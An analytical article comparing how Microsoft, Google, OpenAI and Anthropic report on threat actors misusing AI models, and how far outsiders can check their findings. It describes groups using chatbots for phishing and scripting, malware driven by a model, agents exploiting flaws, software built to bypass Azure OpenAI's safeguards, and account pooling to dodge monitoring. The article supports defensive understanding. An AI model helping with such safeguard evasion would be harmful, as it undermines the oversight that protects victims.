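# Microsoft's reports on AI misuse compared with those of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

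## What the four companies publish and how it began

Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each publish reports on how hackers, fraudsters and propagandists use AI models. The first came out on 14 February 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI together described five groups of government hackers who had been using OpenAI's models. By early December 2026 the four companies had published more than two dozen reports, counting Microsoft's annual security reports. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude and Google makes Gemini. Microsoft and Google also run large cloud and security businesses, and both were tracking hackers before chatbots were widely used.

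That tracking work is called threat intelligence. The people or groups it tracks, who carry out hacking, fraud or covert propaganda, are called threat actors. A threat actor that analysts link to a government is called a state-backed group or an APT, for "advanced persistent threat". Analysts compare the accounts, servers and malicious software from different incidents until they can say that the same people are probably behind them. A judgement that a named group or country is responsible is called an attribution. With an attribution, a security company will often publish indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as a file's fingerprint or a web address, that let other defenders look for the same attacker.

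A misuse report applies this kind of work to AI models. It is a company's public account of threat actors using them, and its contents depend on whether the company can observe chats with a model, customers' computers or the attackers' own servers.

The companies give several reasons for publishing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) argues that other firms need to know what to look for, because threat actors combine AI with websites and social media accounts and sometimes use several companies' models in one operation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also cites a duty to disclose malicious use of the company's services and the hope of giving governments and civil society a clearer view of new threats. The reports also have commercial and political purposes that the companies do not list. Google's reports invite readers to request a demonstration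 of its threat intelligence product, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) opens with the company's economic policy proposals and its case for "democratic AI". These purposes may affect which findings a company publishes, though they do not make any finding wrong.

### The post of 14 February 2024

Microsoft published the longer of the two February 2024 accounts on its security blog. The account profiled five state-backed groups that had used large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Microsoft names groups after weather, using Blizzard for Russia, Sleet for North Korea, Sandstorm for Iran and Typhoon for China.

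Forest Blizzard is a Russian military intelligence group that Microsoft links to Unit 26165 of the GRU. Other companies call it APT28 or Fancy Bear. Its operators asked about satellite communication protocols and radar imaging, which Microsoft thought might relate to the war in Ukraine. They also asked for help with basic scripts for handling files and data.

Emerald Sleet, a North Korean group, had been posing as universities and non-governmental organisations to get foreign experts on the country to share their opinions. It used the models to find such experts and their institutions, and to draft text probably meant for spear-phishing, which is deceptive email written for a particular recipient. It also asked about publicly known software flaws and ordinary web technology.

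The Iranian group, Crimson Sandstorm, is probably connected to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. It asked for phishing emails, including one that posed as a message from an international development agency and another meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the attackers had built. It also asked for help with app and web development, troubleshooting, and avoiding detection on a machine it had already broken into.

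Both remaining groups are Chinese. Charcoal Typhoon's recent targets were mostly in Taiwan, Thailand, Mongolia, Malaysia, France and Nepal. It used the models to research technologies and vulnerabilities and to write and refine scripts. It also used them for translation, which would probably help it approach its targets. Some of its questions were ones an intruder would have after breaking into a system. Salmon Typhoon has a history of targeting US defence contractors. Through 2023 it used the models much like a search engine, asking about intelligence agencies, notable individuals and other hacking groups, and it also had them translate technical papers. When it asked for code that could have had a malicious purpose, the model declined, which is the only refusal the post records.

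Microsoft said attackers were using AI as "another productivity tool" and reported no particularly novel techniques. It also said that it and OpenAI had found no significant attacks using the models they monitored closely. It said it published the findings anyway to expose early, incremental moves by well-known groups. Microsoft was tracking more than 300 threat actors at the time, 160 of them state-backed, and chose the five cases it thought best represented the techniques the industry would need to follow. The post therefore doesn't show how common such use was, among those 300 or more widely.

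### Nine categories and four principles

In an appendix to the post, Microsoft proposed nine categories of LLM use as a shared vocabulary. It was working with MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, and proposed the categories for MITRE's two public catalogues of attacker techniques. ATT&CK covers attacks on computer systems in general, and ATLAS covers threats to AI systems.

Five of the nine appear in the profiles of the groups:

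- reconnaissance, or gathering information on technologies and possible weaknesses
- scripting, the only category that all five groups share
- social engineering, meaning help with the messages that deceive a target
- vulnerability research
- evasion of the systems that flag unusual activity

The other four appear in no profile:

- development of tools and programs, including malicious ones
- crafting of payloads, the part of an attack that does the damage
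- bypassing of security features such as two-factor authentication
- resource development, which takes in the modification of tools and operational planning

Microsoft said that the list drew on "other potential misuse of AI" as well as on its analysis of the groups, so the nine kinds of misuse it names were not necessarily all seen in practice. The appendix also leaves out two labels that the profiles use, one for refining commands on a compromised system and one for technical translation.

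The same post announced four principles for Microsoft's conduct towards state-backed groups, organised manipulators of opinion and the criminal syndicates it tracks. In substance they are these:

- **Action.** When Microsoft detects an identified malicious threat actor using its AI services, it will disrupt the activity, for instance by disabling accounts or limiting access.
- **Notification.** When it detects a threat actor using another provider's AI, it will promptly tell that provider and share the relevant data, so that the provider can verify the finding and decide what to do.
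- **Collaboration.** It will regularly exchange information with other stakeholders about threat actors' use of AI.
- **Transparency.** It will inform the public and stakeholders about actions taken under the principles, including the nature and extent of the use "detected within our systems", as appropriate.

The promise of action covers Microsoft's own AI services, as does the part of the transparency promise about the extent of misuse. The phrase "as appropriate" lets Microsoft decide the timing and the amount of detail. The February 2024 case fits the notification principle more closely, since the accounts were OpenAI accounts and Microsoft had passed what it knew to OpenAI.

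### OpenAI's companion post

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) covers the same five groups. It came out on the same day as Microsoft's post and is about a quarter of the length. It uses Microsoft's names for the groups, gives each a single sentence, and refers readers to the Microsoft post for technical detail. It omits the groups' histories, targets and other names, the nine categories, and the refusal Salmon Typhoon received. The two posts agree closely on what each group asked for.

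Only the shorter post compares the groups' activity with test results. OpenAI wrote that the activity was consistent with earlier tests of GPT-4 by the company and outside experts, which had found that the model offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious hacking beyond what existing tools without AI could already do. That judgement was about OpenAI's leading model in early 2024 and can't be assumed to hold for the models of 2026.

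OpenAI also set out its own four-part approach: monitoring and disrupting misuse, working with the rest of the industry, using what it learns to improve safeguards, and being transparent with the public. The transparency part is very close to Microsoft's. Both refer to the nature and extent of use detected in the company's systems, but OpenAI writes "when warranted" where Microsoft writes "as appropriate".

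### Four series of reports

After February 2024 the two partners published separately. Microsoft has covered AI misuse in several kinds of publication. The most regular is the Digital Defense Report, a general survey of security threats that Microsoft has issued every October since at least 2021. The latest edition, Microsoft (2026), covers July 2025 to June 2026. About 20 of its roughly 100 pages are about AI, and judging by their headings, about half of those are about protecting AI systems from attack. Terrell Cox, a deputy chief information security officer at Microsoft, presented the report on 1 October in *Insights from the 2026 Microsoft Digital Defense Report*.

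Microsoft's fullest single treatment of misuse is "AI as tradecraft", a post of 6 March 2026. It describes how AI helps at each stage of an attack. Many of the examples involve North Koreans who take remote IT jobs at foreign companies under false identities. At least one example, Emerald Sleet's question about a public software flaw, had already appeared in February 2024, which matters when comparing reports by date.

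Two narrower Microsoft posts followed in the autumn. *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) compares how far different North Korean groups have adopted AI. *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes how attackers used agentic AI to find application credentials that organisations had left exposed online, and then to act inside those organisations. Agentic AI means a model set up to plan steps, use tools and act on the results with little human prompting.

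Google came to the subject later and has been the most regular of the four since. Its reports come from the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which published "Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI" in January 2025. An update followed ten months later as Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), on malicious software that calls on a language model while it runs, on the underground market for AI tools, and on state-backed groups' use of Gemini. The *Tracker* then became a series, with a new instalment every two to four months:

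- Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of February 2026 deals with the last quarter of 2025.
- Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of May 2026 has the exploitation of software vulnerabilities as its main subject.
- Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of September 2026 turns to autonomous operations. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* picked out a case in which attackers' agents planned and ran a mass theft of credentials in under six hours.
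- Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of November 2026 continues with agents, including one that, as Markovic reported in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), exploited known flaws without human input.

These documents are long. Google estimates that the September instalment takes 43 minutes to read, and Microsoft estimates 15 or 16 minutes for each of its autumn posts.

OpenAI's reports shifted away from hacking almost at once. The second, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), dealt entirely with influence operations, which are covert campaigns to shift public opinion under a false identity. *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024), published in October of that election year, covered both state-linked hackers and influence operations. Until early 2026 the company usually combined several case studies in one document.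 The last of these documents, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), has eight case studies, of which four concern influence operations and three concern scams. The contents page labels none of them as hacking.

Since then OpenAI has published shorter posts on one or two operations at a time. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of accounts, probably from China. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) is about a fraud ring based in Cambodia, and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) is about the promotion of a self-described "expert community" in Israel. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, covers one Russian and one Iranian case. The Russian operators ran a sham research centre in Latin America, and according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian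 and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), its local staff apparently did not know who they were working for.

Anthropic has published least often. Its first report came out in March 2025. The second, in August, covered five main cases, including extortion, ransomware and employment fraud, according to The Day After AI's *Anthropic Report Highlights AI Misuse in Cyber Extortion, Fraud and Ransomware*. A third, in November, documented a suspected state-sponsored campaign of largely autonomous attacks. The fourth followed ten months later, and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* dates it to 10 September 2026. In those ten months, Anthropic also released a study of 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Unlike the case reports, this study looks for patterns across a whole set of accounts.

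| Company | Publications | Usual format | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | February 2024; Digital Defense Reports each October, most recently 2026; March, October and November 2026 | Blog posts at irregular intervals; an annual survey with a chapter on AI | Hacking; North Korean job fraud |
| Google | January 2025; November 2025; February, May, September and November 2026 | Long updates, every two to four months since late 2025 | Hacking; AI-enabled malware; the criminal market for AI tools; copying of models |
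| OpenAI | February, May and October 2024; February, June and October 2025; February, June, July, August and October 2026 | Bundles of case studies until February 2026, then posts on one or two operations | Influence operations; scams; some hacking |
| Anthropic | March, August and November 2025; September 2026; a study of banned accounts in 2026 | Case reports at intervals of three to ten months | Hacking, fraud and extortion; from 2026 also surveillance, weapons, biology and copying of models |

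### What each series covers

Microsoft and Google write mainly about hacking. When Microsoft's posts on AI discuss fraud or propaganda, it is usually because they involve a group the company already tracks as a hacking threat, as with the North Korean IT workers. Much of OpenAI's reporting covers influence operations and scams, which do harm through text and images that people believe and don't require breaking into a computer.

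Anthropic's September 2026 report has the widest range of any, covering seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons development, and distillation. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities, and Anthropic accuses several Chinese AI companies of doing this to Claude. Google also treats it as misuse and had made it a headline subject in February 2026. Distillation fits oddly with the other six areas because the injured party is the AI company itself and the accused are commercial rivals.

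These differences limit what a reader can learn by counting cases. One OpenAI report describes four influence operations and a Microsoft post on hacking describes none, but this is weak evidence about which companies' AI propagandists use, because the two documents cover different subjects. The cases within a report are also not a representative sample of what the company found. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose them as the most notable and novel.

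## How each company finds misuse and decides who is behind it

These reports differ both because the companies choose different cases and because each company can observe different data, which affects the misuse it finds. Microsoft and Google mostly start with attackers they already know and look for signs that they are using AI. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly start with accounts on their own models, then try to work out who is using them and with what effect. Any of the four may also act on a lead from another company.

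### Microsoft

Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) describes an investigation that began with infrastructure Microsoft had already tied to known groups. Microsoft collected signs of AI use from that infrastructure and gave them to OpenAI, which looked for malicious activity on its own platform. The companies then disabled the accounts of all five groups the paper covers.

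With this method, attribution comes first. Investigators only have to decide whether an account belongs to a known group such as Forest Blizzard, and years of earlier work support the judgement about who that group is. But the method can't find a group that nobody is tracking, or a known group working from servers that Microsoft hasn't discovered. Microsoft also depends on the model's developer to learn what attackers asked the model, unless the attackers used one of Microsoft's own AI services.

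Microsoft can also start from a victim, because it sells security software that runs on customers' computers and has a team that investigates break-ins. Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) describes one such case. In July 2025 the team was investigating a break-in at an organisation. The attackers had been inside its network for several months and had tampered with Microsoft programming tools to make them load malicious files. The investigators searched for other tools that loaded unusual files and found a backdoor, which they named SesameOp. A backdoor is a program that gives an attacker continuing access to a computer.

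The attackers used OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building custom assistants on OpenAI's models, to exchange messages with a backdoor on the victim's computer. They left encrypted commands in an OpenAI account, and the backdoor collected the commands, ran them and posted encrypted results back without using a model. Microsoft told OpenAI, which disabled an account and an API key, the credential that lets a program use the service. OpenAI reviewed the account and found that it had made only limited API calls and had not otherwise used the company's models or services.

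OpenAI could hardly have found this by reading conversations, because there were none. Microsoft needed OpenAI to find the account and check what else it had done. Microsoft concluded that the purpose was long-term espionage, but it named no group or country. The case is also hard to classify as AI misuse, because the attackers misused an AI company's service without using AI.

### Google

Google also started with known groups, but it could look up their prompts itself. For *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), its analysts matched the technical signals they use to track state-backed groups with activity on Google's platforms. They then reviewed the groups' Gemini prompts, with some help from a language model. They found hacking groups from more than 20 countries using Gemini, including over 20 Chinese groups, over 10 Iranian, nine North Korean and three Russian.

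Knowing who the user is changes how an analyst reads a prompt. Many of the Chinese groups' questions could have come from an IT administrator. One group wanted help with Impacket, a networking toolkit that many people use for harmless purposes, and Google judged the request malicious because of who was asking. A North Korean group asked about organisations it had tried to attack in earlier campaigns, which Google had detected and disrupted. A company needs both the prompts and a record of the attacks to make that connection.

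By May 2026 Google was drawing on Gemini, its own research, and the breach investigations of Mandiant, its incident response business. The research and investigations let it find AI use outside Gemini, though in less detail. In one case it examined a criminal group's attack script for a previously unknown software flaw. It had high confidence that an AI model had helped to find and exploit the flaw, but it did not believe the model was Gemini. Its published evidence was the script's textbook formatting, many explanatory notes and invented severity score. Such features can suggest that a model wrote the code, but they show little about which model it was or what the attacker asked for.

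### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's investigators can read an account's prompts and the model's responses, then look for the effects elsewhere. In June 2025, OpenAI described a network that attacked a Pakistani activist in a TikTok video. Investigators counted 220 comments that the network had generated with ChatGPT. The video displayed only 199 comments, so most of them were probably fake. TikTok could see the comments but would have found it much harder to tell that one ChatGPT customer had produced them.

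Attribution is harder for OpenAI, which considers the language of the prompts, the hours when the accounts are active, and what users say about themselves. One user in the same network claimed to work for the Chinese Propaganda Department, but OpenAI had no independent evidence of this. It described the activity as "likely" Chinese in origin.

Prompts can also reveal threats that security companies have missed. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts potentially associated with North Korea whose users had been debugging code. The code contained previously unknown web addresses for hosting program files. OpenAI sent the addresses to an online scanning service, and several security vendors now reliably detect the files.

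Anthropic has found misuse in several ways. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a Chinese threat actor who had used Claude against Vietnamese targets over nine months, and whom analysts found while searching for threats. In another case, automated checks caught North Korean hackers as they signed up. The hackers created four accounts on 22 October 2024. Anthropic's system banned two immediately, and the hackers abandoned the others without entering a prompt. Anthropic identified them largely from internet addresses and domains that Google and the security company Silent Push had already reported, and could only guess what they wanted to use Claude for.

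A model developer can usually tell what a user intends more easily than whether the user succeeded. A request for a phishing email shows what the user wants, but the developer may never learn whether anyone opened the message. In the Vietnamese case, Anthropic could say only that the attacker "appears to have compromised" telecommunications providers and government databases. The developer sees more when attackers use the model to carry out the intrusion, because the commands and some of the stolen data then pass through the model. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic could identify more than 20 organisations targeted by a Russian espionage operation it calls GTG-20006.

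### Hidden users and unreliable counts

Attackers can hide from a model developer by using someone else's account. Anthropic reported a politically motivated hacking campaign that ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. Google described a China-linked group that used software to pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, which can hide any one user's pattern of activity.

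Anthropic no longer considers an attack's sophistication a reliable guide to who is responsible. Analysts could once treat a large and technically demanding campaign as a sign of state backing, but in the 2026 cases Anthropic found individuals sustaining campaigns that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier.

None of the four companies can see the prompts when an attacker runs a model on their own machine. OpenAI found one such project only because its developers, who were probably in China, also used ChatGPT to debug the code. They were building a tool for monitoring social media. The code mostly referred to Llama, which Meta lets people download, as the model for its analysis. OpenAI couldn't tell whether or where the tool was running.

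These gaps are another reason not to treat the number of published cases as a measure of how common misuse is. The three Russian groups in Google's report used Gemini little, and mostly for requests that appeared harmless. Google did not know why, but suggested that Russian groups might be avoiding Western platforms to escape monitoring, using Russian AI products, running models locally or preferring another Western model. Their low use of Gemini could therefore mean that Russian hackers use very little AI or that they use a lot of it elsewhere. Similarly, Iranian groups accounted for three quarters of the influence-operation prompts that Google found, but that figure covers only the use of Gemini by groups that Google tracks, so it does not measure Iran's share of propaganda worldwide.

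The companies also count different things. On North Korean job fraud, OpenAI reported banning dozens of accounts and Microsoft reported disrupting thousands, but Microsoft's figure covers any account associated with the fraud, not only accounts on AI models. And when a company improves its detection, it will find more cases even if misuse stays at the same level.

### North Korean IT workers, as seen by four companies

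The North Korean IT workers send their wages to the regime. In January 2025 Google estimated that the scheme involved thousands of workers and hundreds of affected companies in the United States. All four companies have described how the workers use AI, so the scheme allows a fairly direct comparison of what each company can see.

Google saw one state-backed group using Gemini to draft cover letters, research average salaries and ask about jobs on LinkedIn. Any job seeker might make these requests, but Google thought they were probably part of the IT worker scheme. Its main advantage was that it already knew the group. Google had also observed IT workers outside Gemini, some with accounts on the writing tools Monica and Ahrefs, and some with accounts at Data Annotation Tech, a company that hires people to train AI models. A few months later, *DPRK IT Workers Expanding in Scope and Scale*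 (Collier, 2025) reported that Google and its partners had identified more active operations in Europe.

OpenAI saw more of how the fraud worked. In the February 2025 case, it found users inventing job applicants and referees to vouch for them, writing posts to recruit people who would keep company laptops in their homes, and devising excuses for avoiding video calls or working odd hours. In June, OpenAI distinguished core operators from probable contractors. The core operators tried to automate résumé writing and drafted advertisements for contractors. The contractors, some of them possibly in Africa, completed job applications and used ChatGPT to write messages asking the operators about payment, which an employer would be unlikely to see.

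Anthropic's August 2025 case gives the most detail on what the workers did once they had jobs. About 80% of their Claude use was consistent with active employment. By task, 61% of the activity was front-end web development and 10% was interview preparation. Anthropic concluded that the workers could not write code or communicate professionally without Claude. The usage data can't support a conclusion that strong, because they don't show the work the workers did without Claude.

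Anthropic's full report cites public reporting for the claim that the workers held jobs at Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue. In its announcement, however, Anthropic (2025) said it had "discovered" the use of Claude to get and keep those jobs, so someone who read only the announcement would reasonably think that Anthropic had identified the employers itself.

Microsoft's March 2026 account has more about what employers saw. A group of workers it calls Jasper Sleet used the Faceswap app to put their own faces into stolen identity documents, and in some cases used versions of one AI-generated photo for several false applicants. They also disguised their accents in interviews with voice-changing software. Microsoft can also look for suspicious sign-ins to its customers' systems, which gives it a chance of catching a worker who never uses a monitored AI model.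 It discusses a second group, Coral Sleet, under the same heading, but most of those findings concern malicious software and fake company websites and shouldn't be read as evidence about ordinary IT workers.

The companies also differ in how firmly they connect the activity to North Korea:

| Account | Basis for the attribution | Confidence expressed |
|---|---|---|
| Google, January 2025 | Gemini use by a group that Google already tracked | Treats the group as North Korean; calls the link to the IT worker scheme "likely" |
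| OpenAI, February 2025 | Similarity to behaviour that Microsoft and Google had reported | Possible link; could not determine location or nationality |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | Similarity to the February case and to public reporting | Possible link; could not determine location or nationality |
| Anthropic, August 2025 | Accounts found through public reporting, then through private sharing | Calls the users North Korean without qualification |
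| Microsoft, March 2026 | Microsoft's own tracking of Jasper Sleet and Coral Sleet | Calls both groups North Korean without qualification |

The companies' agreement is weaker evidence than four independent attributions would be, because OpenAI relied on resemblance to what Microsoft and Google had published, and Anthropic found its accounts with the help of other people's reporting. An error in the early attributions could have carried over into the later ones. A US indictment of 14 North Koreans over such a scheme, which OpenAI also cites, provides some support from outside the companies. Each company also observed for itself how the workers used its model, and these observations are consistent with each other.

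### One group under several names

Each company names what it finds differently. Google mostly uses APT or UNC followed by a number. Anthropic uses GTG, for "Generative Threat Group". OpenAI often names an operation after some peculiarity, as with "Sneer Review", the network that attacked the Pakistani activist. For some known groups, it uses other companies' names. A company may also rename a group, as Microsoft did when it changed Storm-1877 to Coral Sleet.

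The companies use different names for some groups, so a reader who adds up the names will count those groups twice. In February 2024 Microsoft reported on the use of AI by Forest Blizzard, a Russian group also known as APT28. Larsen's *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, a Google analyst's summary, notes that Google reported in November 2025 that APT28 was using malicious software called PROMPTSTEAL. Morris's *Google Discloses Gemini AI Abuse by APT Groups* associates UNC2970, Google's name for a North Korean group, with the names Lazarus Group, Diamond Sleet and Hidden Cobra.

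The same operation can also appear in two companies' reports. Anthropic wrote that its attribution of GTG-20006 was consistent with public reporting linking the attackers to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian group. The attackers had taken over hotel guest WiFi systems to reach people connected with Ukraine. Microsoft had published a report on that technique in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch. Without Anthropic's note, a reader could easily mistake GTG-20006, Midnight Blizzard and CaptiveCrunch for three separate threats.

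However, it isn't safe to treat all groups with similar names as the same. Each company defines groups from its own evidence, and Microsoft wrote only that its groups "overlap" with those of other researchers, not that they are identical. For example, Microsoft found signs of AI-written code in a sample of the OtterCookie malware and linked that sample to Coral Sleet. Anthropic links OtterCookie to a North Korean campaign that uses fake job offers to infect software developers' computers, and the four accounts created in October 2024 belonged to that campaign. Coral Sleet may have been behind those accounts, but separate groups can share software, so the OtterCookie link alone isn't enough to treat Coral Sleet and the group behind the campaign as one.

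## What each company discloses and what outsiders can check

A company that publishes a misuse report keeps most of the evidence behind it. Outsiders can't read the chats, and they can rarely ask the victims, because the companies usually don't name them. How much outsiders can check depends on what each company publishes, which varies a good deal among the four.

### Eight questions to ask of a report

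1. What period does it cover? Without dates, an old case can look like a new one.
2. How many accounts or cases did the company find? A striking case may be one of ten or one of ten thousand.
3. Which model did the threat actor use? What an attacker managed with a small, old model may be a poor guide to the newest one.
4. Does the company quote real prompts? They can reveal what the user wanted and how much the user already knew.
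5. Does it give indicators of compromise? Other defenders can test these against their own records.
6. What harm followed, and to how many victims?
7. What are the grounds for attribution, and how confident is the company?
8. How did the company choose its cases?

The table applies these questions to one recent report from each company.

| Question | Microsoft, March 2026 | Google, May 2026 | OpenAI, 8 October 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
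|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | None given | Since its February 2026 report | Dates for individual articles and incidents | December 2025 to August 2026 |
| Accounts or cases | "Thousands of accounts" tied to fake IT workers; no figure for accounts on AI models | No total | Two operations | Numbered cases; no total of accounts |
| Model | Rarely named | Gemini in many cases; one exact version for a piece of malware | ChatGPT | Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus |
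| Prompts | Short illustrations | One quoted at length | Describes what the operators asked for | Describes the attackers' workflows step by step |
| Indicators | No list; general search queries for customers | No list; names malware and tools | Names the sham think tank and its invented leader, but not the outlets that ran articles | Lists for several hacking cases |
| Harm | No victims or losses counted | Described for some cases | Ratings for spread, with fact-checks and official denials | Victims and stolen records counted in many cases |
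| Attribution | Names groups it tracks, without giving the grounds | Names or describes groups, with little on the grounds | Language, apparent location and interests of the users; no agency named | Varies by case; some grounds given |
| Choice of cases | Examples of "broader trends" | Not explained | Both operations used false fronts | The most notable and novel |

Microsoft's post is the hardest of the four to check. It presents one example prompt, "Create a list of 100 Greek names", as the type that threat actors "might use". The post includes two hunting queries, which customers can use to search their own records. These look for forged emails and risky sign-ins in general, and one has a placeholder for the customer's own web domain. Both would also fit a post about ordinary phishing. Much of the long advice section concerns Microsoft's own products. Only customers with a licence for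 its Defender security software can read the further reports on the groups involved.

Microsoft's easiest claim to check is that a sample of the OtterCookie malware shows signs of AI help. The company cites green ticks and red crosses in the code and chatty notes by the malware's author. Another analyst with a copy of the sample could look for the same features.

Google quotes a prompt in which a user casts Gemini as a security expert and asks it to look for serious flaws in a router, so readers can see the false pretext for themselves. Google's most striking finding, a criminal group's exploit built with AI, is harder to check because Google names neither the criminals nor the software they planned to attack. The software's maker can check more, since Google told it about the flaw. Outsiders can also check more of what Google reports about PROMPTSPY, an Android program that uses Gemini to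 operate a victim's phone. The security company ESET found it first, and Google then reported further abilities, which anyone with a copy can test. Google also says it had not found the propaganda that users made with Gemini anywhere in circulation.

Anthropic answers more of the questions than Microsoft or Google. For instance, it reports that one group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body. Its dates are slightly inconsistent, since the stated period is nine months but the introduction refers to the past eight months and the hacking chapter to the past six.

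Such detail also lets readers see where a case is less clear than its label. Anthropic calls GTG-10007 a sustained espionage operation by Chinese speakers who were probably in Changsha. Two were undergraduates, and one was applying for a hacking job at a security company. Their automated tools searched foreign government networks, but Anthropic says the operators limited their hands-on break-ins to victims inside China. These facts leave room for other explanations, such as students building a portfolio, though they don't rule out espionage.

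None of the four reports gives the total number of accounts behind its cases. Anthropic's separate study of 832 banned accounts comes closer to doing so. The accounts came from both automated safeguards and human investigators, and staff summarized each one. The study leaves out anyone Anthropic failed to catch, but the company didn't choose the accounts for being unusual.

### Microsoft's promise and the Storm-2139 case

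In February 2024 Microsoft promised to inform the public about the nature and extent of threat actors' use of AI within its own systems. Its March 2026 post describes the nature of misuse at length but gives almost no information about its extent. Microsoft doesn't say how many accounts it closed on its own AI services, and it often leaves unclear whether an example came from those services or from another company's. Readers therefore can't use the post to judge how much misuse occurs on Microsoft's own AI services. The promise allowed Microsoft to disclose "as appropriate", so these omissions may not breach it.

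Microsoft disclosed more in a lawsuit it filed in December 2024 against ten unnamed people in the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia. According to the complaint, Microsoft discovered in July 2024 that someone was using API keys stolen from its customers to get into the Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells access to OpenAI's models. The defendants allegedly built software to bypass the service's safeguards and resold the access. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on.

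In February 2025 Microsoft amended the complaint to name four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It called the network Storm-2139 and divided its members into creators, who made the tools, providers, who adapted and sold them, and users, who produced the forbidden images, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

Microsoft disclosed much more on the eight questions in this case than in the March 2026 post. It gave dates, the service involved, the method of access, the names of individuals and the kind of harm. A company seeking a court order has to give a judge evidence, which it doesn't have to do for a blog post. These are still one side's allegations, and Microsoft withheld some information here too. It left the images and prompts out of its filings to avoid spreading them, and it didn't identify two people in Illinois and Florida, to protect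 possible criminal investigations. The case also concerns a single criminal network, so the public can't learn from it how often state-backed groups use Azure's AI.

### OpenAI's impact scale and "Dark Clark"

OpenAI rates how far influence operations spread, using a scale that Ben Nimmo published in 2020, before he joined the company. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, defined six categories:

- Category 1: the operation stays in one community on one platform.
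- Category 2: it reaches several platforms or several communities, but not both.
- Category 3: it reaches several communities across several social media platforms.
- Category 4: mainstream media amplify it.
- Category 5: celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
- Category 6: it leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

Nimmo designed the scale around evidence that other researchers can see, such as posts and news stories. Most of the operations OpenAI finds score low. In OpenAI's *Threat Intel Report* (2024), none of the five operations scored above Category 2. In August 2026, OpenAI put the Russian campaign to promote a supposed expert community in Israel at the lower end of Category 3.

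The first Category 5 case came on 8 October 2026. OpenAI named it "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, the invented leader of a fake research centre that Russian operators ran in Latin America. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. In one report, they claimed to have posed as an education authority in Lima, Peru, in May 2026 and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose legacy is disputed between Ukrainians and Poles. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and some included a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament, the kind of political attention that fits Category 5.

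Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, describes other publicly visible effects. During protests in Bolivia in May, the group released a fake recording of a water company employee seemingly warning that the government would cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it. In March, Lupa Media reported on a TikTok video that falsely accused Ecuador's government of recruiting citizens to fight for Ukraine.

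Outsiders can fairly easily check that these falsehoods spread, because the press stories, the report on the video and the denial are public. It is much harder to check whether this group was behind them, because that claim depends partly on ChatGPT records that only OpenAI holds. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI warned that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI did not name a group or agency as responsible, although the users wrote in Russian, appeared to be in Russia, and asked about Politology, reportedly a successor to the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's influence operations, far more than about any other Russian organisation.

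The same report covered an Iranian operation that placed almost 100 articles under seven false names. OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the operation's social media comments Category 2. Antoniuk notes that OpenAI named none of the outlets, although it reported that one had nearly two million Facebook followers. The American broadcaster NPR then identified two of them, Middle East Monitor and the community section of Daily Kos. Daily Kos told NPR that this section was separate from its staff reporting, and a notice on its site says that staff don't review community posts before they appear. A post that no editor has read is closer to social media than to press coverage, which matters for the rating. The rating probably still holds, because the articles ran in about a dozen outlets, but outsiders couldn't have raised this point without knowing the outlets' names.

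The August case was easier for others to follow up because OpenAI named the organisation, the International Burke Institute, and published screenshots from its website. OpenAI also checked 36 articles from the site and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* adds that UNICEF denied the website's claim that it was a partner of the institute. The institute disputed press coverage of OpenAI's findings but did not address UNICEF's denial.

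A low rating doesn't always mean that an operation failed. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits only campaigns that want a mass audience. Anthropic had raised the same problem in 2025, after finding a paid service whose fake personas promoted clients' political messages. The company wanted a way to assess operations that build relationships and become part of online communities. The scale also measures how widely a message spread, which doesn't show whether it changed anyone's mind.

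### The dispute over GTG-1002

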